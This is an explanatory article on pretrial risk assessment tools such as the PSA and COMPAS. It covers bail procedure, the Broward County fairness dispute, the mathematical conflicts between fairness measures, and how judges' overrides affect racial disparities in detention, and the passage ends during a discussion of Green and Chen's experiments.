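# Pretrial risk assessment: how fairness claims about an algorithm fared once judges used it

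## How bail decisions are made and what a risk assessment tool does

Pretrial risk assessment is the use of a formula to predict whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Courts in much of the United States give these predictions to the judges who decide whether to release or detain people before trial. The formulas, known as risk assessment tools, are often short enough to print on one page. Supporters have claimed that the scores are accurate and fair to defendants of different races, and critics have disputed this. The judge makes the decision after considering the score alongside much other information, and a statute or local table may attach an action to the score. A claim about the scores can therefore be true even if the number of people in the county jail doesn't change. Developers of AI models face a similar difficulty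 when they test a model on its own and other people then use it.

### From arrest to the hearing

A court sets bail before any finding of guilt, so it may not use bail as punishment. R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), a think-tank paper that favours risk assessment, says restrictions at this stage can be justified only to bring the person back to court and, where the facts support it, to protect the public.

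In some states, magistrates, hearing officers and justices of the peace can set bail, as Smith (2026) notes in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*. In Kentucky, a pretrial specialist interviews the arrested person at the jail, a separate employee scores the risk assessment tool, and the specialist must telephone a judge within 24 hours of booking. For that call, the judge receives the police citation, a report with the risk scores and a recommendation, the person's Kentucky court history and any record from other states, according to Darcy (2026) in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*. Pretrial staff may also release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours without the case going to a judge.

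Where there is a bail hearing, it is usually short. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that nearly all took between four and six minutes. Judges in those counties announced between 49 and 88 percent of their decisions without giving a reason. Hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, were even shorter before a federal court intervened in 2017. Up to 45 people appeared one after another before a hearing officer on video, for a minute or two each. They almost never had a lawyer and were often told not to speak. The officers had a schedule of bail amounts for each offence, and Smith reports that they departed from it in fewer than one in five cases in 2015. The shortest hearings are probably those in The Texas Tribune's *Dallas County Bail Machine* (2018), which describes footage in which most encounters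 between judge and defendant lasted no more than 15 seconds.

Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act abolished cash bail in September 2023. Stemen and Griffin then found that hearings at which a prosecutor sought detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that promotes risk assessment tools along with other reforms, calls such hearings the exception. In most places, a defendant has one first appearance that lasts a few minutes.

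The judge has several options. Non-financial release requires a promise to return to court but no deposit. Wisconsin courts call this a signature bond, and others call it release on one's own recognizance. The judge may add conditions, such as regular check-ins, an order to stay away from a named person, or an electronic ankle monitor. With cash bail, the defendant must deposit money to be released. In many states, a defendant who cannot raise the money can pay a bail bond agent to guarantee it, typically for a nonrefundable fee of 10 percent. In some cases, the law allows the judge to detain a defendant without setting bail. In Illinois, a prosecutor seeking detention must show by clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would address the risk.

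The law usually gives judges a long list of factors to weigh. In Texas, these include the nature of the offence, the defendant's ability to make bail, and the safety of victims and the community. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Illinois list, which includes criminal and psychiatric history, access to weapons, employment and family ties. Kentucky's statute also requires the court to consider the risk assessment (FindLaw). No judge can work through a list like that in four minutes, so a price schedule or a score is an obvious shortcut.

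Mistakes in bail decisions can seriously harm defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make a person lose a job, and jail also puts pressure on people to plead guilty, since a plea is often the fastest way out. Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson, whose Harris County study Smith summarises, found that detention made misdemeanour defendants 25 percent more likely to plead guilty. They estimated that about 17 percent of the detained defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been free. They also found signs that detention led to more crime later, so jailing a low-risk person may not even make the public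 safer.

### Inputs, score, level and recommendation

People who argue about "the algorithm" used in bail decisions may mean any of four things. The input data are the facts about the defendant. The score is the number the formula calculates from those facts. The risk level is a label, such as "moderate", for a band of scores. The recommendation is the action a statute or local table assigns to the score or level.

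The inputs, score and risk level are all used to predict risk. A recommendation also requires a judgment about how much jail time a given risk of a missed hearing justifies, which data can't provide. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions and notes that identical predictions can lead to many different recommendations. Two counties can therefore use the same formula and disagree about whom to release without either having made a statistical error.

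Kentucky's 2011 checklist illustrates the distinction because it made no recommendation for its first three months, until a law of June 2011 added one. The table lists the checklist's twelve questions, as McKay reprints them, with scores for an invented defendant who has no verified local address, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, one earlier failure to appear and a history of drug abuse. The last column shows his scores if he also has another case pending.

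| Question | Points | Defendant | With a pending case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or under 12 months in the area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Active warrant or prior failure to appear, felony or misdemeanour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior failure to appear, criminal traffic violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
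| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 24 | 8 | 15 |

Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The pending case, an accusation that no court has yet decided, adds 7 points and moves the defendant from moderate risk, with 8 points, to high risk, with 15. Without a pending case, a person would need 14 of the remaining 17 points to be rated high. Judges saw only the risk level, so they could not distinguish a score of 6 from a 13, while a one-point difference between 13 and 14 appeared to them as a different level of risk.

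In 2013 Kentucky replaced the checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. According to APPR (2021), researchers built it on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and checked it on another 500,000. The PSA leaves out the checklist's questions about address, work and drugs. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, failures to appear in the past two years, older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not included. By contrast, COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the best-known dispute over fairness, has hundreds of inputs and a formula that outsiders cannot inspect.

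The PSA uses these factors to make separate predictions of failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points. For failure to appear, a pending charge adds 1, any prior conviction adds 1, a missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 (two or more add 4), and an older missed hearing adds 1. The total, between 0 and 7, is converted to a score from 1 to 6. The new-arrest score also runs from 1 to 6, but a pending charge adds 3 points and being 22 or younger adds 2. The prediction for violence is only a flag, raised when the total reaches 4 points.

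Suppose the defendant is 30, faces a non-violent charge, has never served a sentence and missed his one hearing last year. He gets 3 points for failure to appear, which convert to a score of 4, and 2 points for new arrest, which convert to a score of 2. If he also has a pending case, his points rise to 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest, and both scores are 4. The tool does not flag him with or without the pending case.

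The effect of the pending case depends on the jurisdiction. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the table that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied recommended a signature bond whenever both scores were below 5, except for certain serious charges, extradited defendants and people with the violence flag. The defendant gets that recommendation with or without the pending case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* turns each pair of scores into a risk level from 1 to 5, and the pending case moves him from level 2 to level 4.

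Local officials choose these tables. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes how courts, prosecutors and public defenders agree on one, based on local policy, statutes and the money available for supervision. New Jersey's version adds instructions for specific charges, so a murder charge leads to a recommendation against release whatever the scores. Dane County's table recommended cash bail, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* now leaves both cash bail and detention out of the table, on the view that a judge should consult it only after deciding to release. The guide also prefers the term "presumptive" conditions to "recommendations". A finding about "the PSA" in one county may therefore concern a rather different instrument from the PSA in the next county, even though the nine factors and the points are the same.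 The guide also says that a county starting out does not know how often its own people at each score will succeed on release, and has to use figures from elsewhere.

The outcome the PSA predicts also differs from the legal ground for detention. The PSA counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Illinois law permits detention for "willful flight", which means a deliberate attempt to avoid prosecution and does not include an isolated missed date. If someone misses court once because their car broke down and the court issues a warrant, a prediction that they would fail to appear counts as correct, even though the missed date alone is not willful flight.

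### The selective labels problem

These predictions are hard to check because a court sees how people behave on release only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a tool rates 30 of 100 defendants high risk, and the judge jails exactly those 30. Of the 70 released, 7 miss court and 63 turn up. The court's records can't show how many of the 30 in jail would have missed court. If 20 would have, the judge jailed 10 people needlessly, and the false positive rate, here the share rated high risk among all those who would come to court if released, is 10 out of 73, or 14 percent. If only 5 would have, the judge jailed 25 people needlessly, and the rate is 25 out of 88, or 28 percent.

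Cash bail complicates this further, since some defendants pay and are released. In *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69 percent of defendants on their own recognizance, and 15 percent of those failed to appear. They set bail for the other 31 percent, of whom 45 percent eventually got out and 9 percent failed to appear. The 9 percent is probably a share of everyone given bail, including the majority who stayed in jail and could not miss a hearing, because that reading best fits the paper's overall rate of 13 percent. Among those who got out, the rate would then be about 20 percent, higher than among defendants released without bail. Even that figure doesn't show how the same people would have behaved without a deposit at stake. For this reason, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the Dane County data, treats the outcome under a signature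 bond as unknown whenever the judge set cash bail.

Developers face the same problem as evaluators because earlier bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that the tools are meant to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Judges have a reason to be harsh. McKay notes that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released person misses court or commits a crime, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

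### Hopes, fears and present use

Supporters thought better predictions would correct some of this. If most defendants are low risk and judges can see which ones, judges can release more of them with no rise in crime or missed hearings. APPR made that claim for the PSA in 2021. Supporters also expected less bias, because a formula gives defendants with the same record the same points.

Critics doubted that the record was neutral. Yacoby and colleagues collect the main objections: the data carry the effects of past discrimination into the score, the tools move discretion to other people instead of removing it, and they lend legitimacy to policies that keep many people in jail. The first objection applies to the new-arrest score because arrests depend on where police go as well as on who breaks the law. Segal and colleagues cite Chicago figures in which between 61 and 72 percent of the people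 arrested each year from 2018 to 2024 were Black, in a city whose population is 31 percent Black. Neither those figures nor a formula fitted to arrests can separate the effects of policing from those of offending. Still, the judge with four minutes and a price schedule is working from much of the same record, and much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the tool with that judge or with releasing more people.

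The tools have spread in the meantime. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and close to 150 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County, Harris County and Dallas County. Three of those counties and cities started in 2026. The PSA is one of dozens of tools, and Albright, citing a 2020 survey, writes that every state uses some algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system.

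Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, has had the PSA since 2015. In May and June 2025, volunteers trained by a coalition that campaigned against cash bail watched 167 detention hearings there. About three in ten defendants had low scores that pointed to release with limited conditions, and judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80 percent of them. Prosecutors had already asked for detention in all of these cases, so the results don't show how Cook County treats low scores in general. Two thirds of the hearings Segal and colleagues describe were about gun possession, and the PSA records nothing about a current charge except whether it is violent.

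## COMPAS in Broward County: what it means to call a score fair

The best-known dispute over the fairness of a risk assessment tool began when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues. The article was about the use of Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in Broward County, Florida. The reporters concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this, and three criminal justice researchers who reanalysed the reporters' data found no bias. The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which of them would show that a score is fair. Mathematical work soon afterwards explained why a tool like COMPAS could not pass both sides' tests.

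### ProPublica's data and error rates

The article opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, but dropped them when a woman came running. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS scored Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing from a warehouse.

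ProPublica's statistical argument is in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since Broward mainly used COMPAS to decide on pretrial release. They then searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found matching errors in 3.75 percent. For most of the analysis, recidivism meant an offence that led to a new jail booking within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count.

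COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters combined medium and high because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The table gives the reporters' counts for Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
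| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score. For Black defendants, that was 805 of 1,795 people. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

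ProPublica also found, using a regression, that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and later recidivism. This is weaker evidence because Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't check whether the regression treats the inputs as COMPAS does. ProPublica also grouped age, the strongest predictor of a high score, into only three bands.

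### The replies

In its defence, Northpointe divided the number of mistaken medium and high scores by all medium and high scores, whereas ProPublica had divided it by the number of defendants with no new arrest. COMPAS gave 2,174 Black defendants in the table a medium or high score, and 63 percent of them had a new arrest. Among the 854 white defendants with such scores, 59 percent did. The share of medium and high scores that turned out wrong was therefore 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants. This share is easily confused with the false positive rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes ProPublica's finding as if the reporters had divided by the people labelled high risk.

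Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, analyzed 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and reported "no evidence of racial bias". A given score went with roughly the same chance of a new arrest in both groups. Among people rated low, 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium and 73 and 75 percent for high. In each group, a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers predicted arrests from age, sex and score, adding race made no significant difference.

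Their case is less secure for violent offences. Among people rated high on the violence scale, 38 percent of white defendants and 47 percent of Black defendants had a new violent arrest. The racial difference was not statistically significant once the model included the score. But only 12 percent of all white defendants had a new violent arrest, so the test could have missed a real difference.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for testing the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants. They wrote that Northpointe had built those scales for people on probation or parole, and that COMPAS has a separate pretrial scale, which the reporters did not test. But Broward gave the recidivism scales to pretrial defendants, and Flores and colleagues used the same pretrial sample for their own tests. If the scales are unsuitable for pretrial defendants, the county's use of them is at least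 as serious a problem as ProPublica's analysis.

The critics also complained that the reporters had merged the medium and high levels. When the critics counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 5 percent for white defendants and 14 percent for Black defendants, but the ratio between them rose from about two to nearly three. Their complaint about statistical significance was better founded, because ProPublica had concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups partly from a result with a p-value just above the usual 0.05 limit, in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

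### Three measures of fairness

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the measures the two sides used. Each requires a certain rate to be equal in both groups.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Broward, new arrest for any offence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The rate of new arrest among people with the same score, at every score | Roughly equal |
| Predictive parity | The rate of new arrest among everyone above a cut-off, known as the positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% Black, 59% white |
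| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate at that cut-off | 45% and 28% Black, 23% and 48% white |

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. If 9s and 10s make up a larger share of one group's scores above the cut-off, that group's overall rate of new arrest above the cut-off will be higher, even if each score corresponds to the same rate of new arrest in both groups.

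A score can also pass a fairness test for race and fail the same test for sex. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women with the same rating. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

A judge needs calibration to know what a score means. If a 7 meant a different risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants, the judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone like him gets a high score.

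### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the measures are tied together by an identity, which holds for any group at any cut-off:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate, p, is the share of the group with a new arrest, so p/(1 − p) is the number of people with a new arrest for each person without one. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged, or scored above the cut-off. The middle term is the number of wrong flags for each correct flag. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the number of people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

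If a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, its false positive rate will still differ between them when their base rates differ. In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent, and the tool flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest. Since 60 percent of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 40 percent. In the second group, the base rate is 40 percent. The tool flags 240 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest, so it must flag 400 people in total, including 160 of the 600 who will have no new arrest. The false positive rate is about 27 percent.

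The base rates in Broward were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Putting the Black base rate into the formula with the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate raises the false positive rate from 23 percent to 38 percent. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. The rest is mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

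Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPV equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to around 70 percent, so the tool would miss most of those it is supposed to find. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) estimated the effects of such adjustments, using Broward data and rules that detain the riskiest 30 percent of defendants. Rules that also met common definitions of fairness detained some low-risk people and reduced expected public safety.

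Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores with no cut-off. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of people who will be arrested again is the same in both groups, and that the average score of people who will not be arrested again is also the same in both groups.

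If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and y the average score of those who will not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

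The conflict therefore disappears only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, a tool can meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but a badly designed one could still fail them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to judges' own estimates of risk, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's intuition would not avoid the conflict.

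Neither result justifies every gap in error rates, because the size of a gap also depends on the choice of inputs. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied Broward pretrial cases from 2013 to 2016 and found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods hardly improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates. A developer could avoid that wider gap by leaving such data out, with almost no loss of accuracy.

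### Arrests as a measure of crime

All these calculations treat a new arrest as if it were a new offence. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, objects that researchers wrongly treat arrest records as fixed facts about individuals, when the records also reflect policing. Angwin and colleagues counted offences as minor as driving with an expired licence, for which an arrest depends heavily on whether an officer is there to stop the car. Police also fail to solve many serious offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. So some people in the "no new arrest" rows of ProPublica's table had probably committed new offences.

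Arrest records miss some offences, which distorts the comparison less if police catch offenders at the same rate in both groups. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group commit a new offence, but police arrest 400 of them in one group and 300 in the other. The recorded base rates are 40 and 30 percent, although the groups offend equally. A score calibrated to arrests will be higher on average in the first group, and a test against arrest records won't detect the error. The false positive rates are distorted too, because the records count uncaught offenders as people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's test and its critics' test both have this problem, and the Broward data can't show how large it is.

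Heavier policing can also distort the tool's inputs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example in which 3 percent of people in each of two groups are violent, but policing leaves more of the non-violent people in one group with risk factors on their records. The same tool is right about more than half of the people it flags in the less-policed group and only 11 percent in the other. A gap that large would be obvious if researchers could observe violence directly. When they measure arrests instead, the policing that adds risk factors may also add arrests and hide part of the gap.

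Flores and colleagues reply that racial differences in arrest rates reflect defendants' behaviour and the justice system, and are not evidence of bias in the test. They accept that policing, prosecution and judges may be biased against poor minorities, but argue that a tool based on objective data could still reduce that bias. Their first point is a fair defence of COMPAS as a forecast of arrests, but a judge who wants to know whether someone is dangerous needs a forecast of crime. Their second point is a claim about what happens in court, and testing it requires comparing judges who have the scores with judges who do not.

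Researchers have continued to reanalyse the Broward data without settling the matter. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods of causal inference and estimated racial bias in the dataset at 12 to 19 percent. It also estimated bias against Hispanic defendants at 5 to 9 percent, whereas ProPublica's regression had found them less likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. The newer methods still rely on the recorded variables, and the records do not show which offenders the police missed.

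Even the base rate depends on how researchers build the sample. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed 8,690 Broward defendants from their first release and stopped following anyone who returned to custody without a new offence. About 28 percent had a new arrest, compared with 45 percent across all races in ProPublica's error analysis. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for whom to include and how long to follow them. Because the base rate is the p in Chouldechova's identity, these choices also affect the size of the error-rate gap that the identity predicts.

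### What judges did with the scores

ProPublica and its critics both compared scores with later arrests. Neither measured whether a high score led a judge to set a higher bail or keep someone in jail, so their findings are only about the tool. Using them to conclude that Broward's bail decisions were fair or unfair would be an example of what Movva, following earlier scholars, calls the framing trap.

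Chouldechova then considered a rule that gives everyone above the cut-off the maximum penalty and everyone below it the minimum. Under this rule, among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a medium or high score meant 30 days in jail and a low score meant none, Black defendants with no new arrest would have spent an average of about 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest. She also applied sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward data and found that Black defendants would have received longer average sentences at almost every level of charge. These sentences are hypothetical, and real judges can ignore a score.

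In 2018, Bo Cowgill studied whether COMPAS scores influenced judges in Broward by comparing detention just above and just below the cut-offs between risk labels. COMPAS labels a defendant who scores 4 low risk and one who scores 5 medium risk. If defendants near the cut-off are otherwise similar, a jump in detention there is evidence that the label influenced the judge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites Cowgill as finding that judges sometimes used the scores to guide bail decisions, and that longer detention affected defendants' later outcomes, including recidivism.

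The scores may have changed the arrests that both sides used to test them. If detention increased later crime in Broward, as it seems to have done in Harris County, a medium score could have led to a longer jail stay, and the longer stay to a new arrest, which would then count as a correct prediction. Both sides' tests also face the selective labels problem.

Evidence on race comes from sentencing, the later stage at which Wisconsin's courts considered COMPAS in State v. Loomis. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compares how often judges included confinement in criminal sentences before and after Broward adopted COMPAS, using more than 10,000 court records. Judges were much less likely to confine people with low scores than they had been to confine comparable people before COMPAS, and much more likely to confine people with high scores. The estimates show that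 confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the racial disparity grew because Black defendants tended to have higher scores and so benefited less. A comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of COMPAS from other changes in the county, and the results may not carry over to bail because these defendants had already been convicted.

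## How a guarantee about scores fails when a judge decides

The developer of a risk assessment tool can measure the racial disparity in its recommendations before any court uses it, and may then promise a county that the disparity will stay below some limit. But judges decide whom to detain, so the promise holds for detention only if they follow the tool's recommendations. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that such a promise leaves out much of the system that determines whether defendants are treated fairly. They called this mistake the framing trap, a term Movva later applied to research on fair algorithms.

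### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues wrote for computer scientists who try to build fair machine-learning algorithms. Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything outside it, which makes code easier to reuse. A fairness test then covers different things depending on what the researcher counts as the system. The paper distinguishes three such choices, which it calls frames.

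In the algorithmic frame, the researcher asks only how well the model's outputs fit the data, for example whether a tool predicts new arrests among people it was not built on. Nothing in this frame refers to groups of people, so fairness can't be defined. The data frame adds the inputs and outputs, including each person's race. Calibration and equal error rates belong here, as does nearly all of the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output. The output of this larger system is the judge's decision, and a prediction that someone will miss court is only one input to it.

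In an example from Selbst and colleagues, the developer of a pretrial tool guarantees a court that if it uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will be no more than X percent. But some judges defer to the tool, some ignore it, and some may depart from it in biased ways. Selbst and colleagues argue that a judge who follows the tool only some of the time has in effect moved the threshold, and the guarantee that holds at the new threshold may be much weaker. If she departs from the tool more often in some types of case than in others, there may be no guarantee at all.

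The paper goes too far when it also argues that fairness is a property of legal and social systems, and that calling a tool fair on its own is a category error. Judges need calibrated scores, and a developer can test for calibration without studying the court. The argument about the guarantee is stronger because it depends only on the fact that judges can disagree with the tool. Such disagreement doesn't necessarily increase disparity, though, and the paper offers no data on whether it does.

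### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a tool recommends detention for a share r of a group. Judges release a share a of those defendants, and they detain a share b of everyone else. The group's detention rate is then:

r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

Suppose r is 30 percent for Black defendants and 25 percent for white defendants, and the developer has promised a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The table shows the detention rates that result from four ways of using the same recommendations.

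| What judges do | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Override at the same rates for both groups (a and b both 20%) | 38% | 35% | 3 points |
| Override in white defendants' favour (a = 40%, b = 10% for them; both 20% for Black defendants) | 38% | 22.5% | 15.5 points |
| Follow every detention recommendation and also detain everyone rated moderate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

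Of every 100 Black defendants, the tool would detain 30. When the override rates are the same for both groups, judges release 6 of those 30 and detain 14 of the other 70, so they detain 38 in total. The same calculation for white defendants gives 35. The gap falls from 5 points to 3, a factor of (1 − a − b), or 0.6, because overrides that ignore race shrink any difference the tool produced. The developer's promise has held, and a county that watched only the gap would count this as an improvement, but judges are detaining more people in both groups than the tool recommended.

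If judges treat white defendants more leniently, the gap is about three times the promised limit. Judges could do this without intending to favour white defendants. White defendants might more often have a private lawyer or a job to go back to, and a judge might respond to that. The formula includes only the difference in override rates, not the reasons for it. It also leaves out whether the overrides were wise, which they could be if a judge knows something important that the tool doesn't count.

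The largest gap in the table comes from a rule that does not use race. The tool rates 30 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants as moderate. Every judge releases only people rated low, so defendants with the same rating always get the same treatment. In the formula, a is zero for everyone, but b is 30 out of 70, or 43 percent, for Black defendants and 15 out of 75, or 20 percent, for white defendants. This is a clear case of the moved threshold that Selbst and colleagues describe. The developer could have calculated the result in advance from the scores, but only if they knew which threshold judges would actually use.

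Judges can also override the tool without changing the gap between groups. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants. Judges reject 20 percent of the recommendations to detain in each group. They also reject 20 percent of the recommendations to release Black defendants and 17.3 percent of those to release white defendants. As a result, they detain 38 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants, so the gap is still 5 points. Someone who saw only that gap might conclude that judges were following the tool, although they had rejected a fifth of its recommendations to detain.

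Even a small share of overrides can break the guarantee. Suppose judges override 5 percent of release recommendations for Black defendants and 5 percent of detention recommendations for white defendants, and no others. The detention rates are then 33.5 percent for Black defendants and 23.75 percent for white defendants, a gap of almost 10 points. A county needs a and b for each group to predict the gap, and a developer can't get those from the data used to build the tool.

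The recommendations themselves can also change. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, notes that people use discretion when they define the risk, produce the input data, set the thresholds and respond to the predictions. In the formula, a and b cover only the response, while the other three choices affect r. Some tools rely on interviews, and Green cites research in which the staff who scored them interpreted the answers to reach the level they thought appropriate. They played down risk factors for minority defendants with low-level offences, and interpreted the facts to raise the scores of people accused of sexual or violent offences. Thresholds vary so much that a tool's highest risk category can correspond to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 percent.

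In New Jersey, courts released several defendants facing gun charges who were then arrested again. The attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the tool to recommend detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their predicted risk. This kind of change leaves the predictions the same but can raise r by different amounts for Black and white defendants, depending on who faces the charges.

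### Experiments with lay participants

Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran a series of online experiments to find out how people actually respond to a score.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts in large American counties had released before trial. It predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, using age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and past failures to appear. The tool was well calibrated and about as accurate as COMPAS or the PSA. They then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated their risk, with a bonus for accuracy. All participants saw the defendant's race and gender, as a judge would, and some, chosen at random, also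 saw the tool's prediction.

Seeing the prediction made people more accurate. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7 to 14.8 percent, although the tool's own rate was lower, at 10.1 percent. Participants matched the tool exactly in 40.8 percent of their estimates for both Black and white defendants, but their disagreements with it differed by race. They went above the tool's figure in 30.0 percent of estimates for Black defendants and 22.0 percent for white defendants, and below it in 29.2 percent for Black defendants and 37.2 percent for white defendants.

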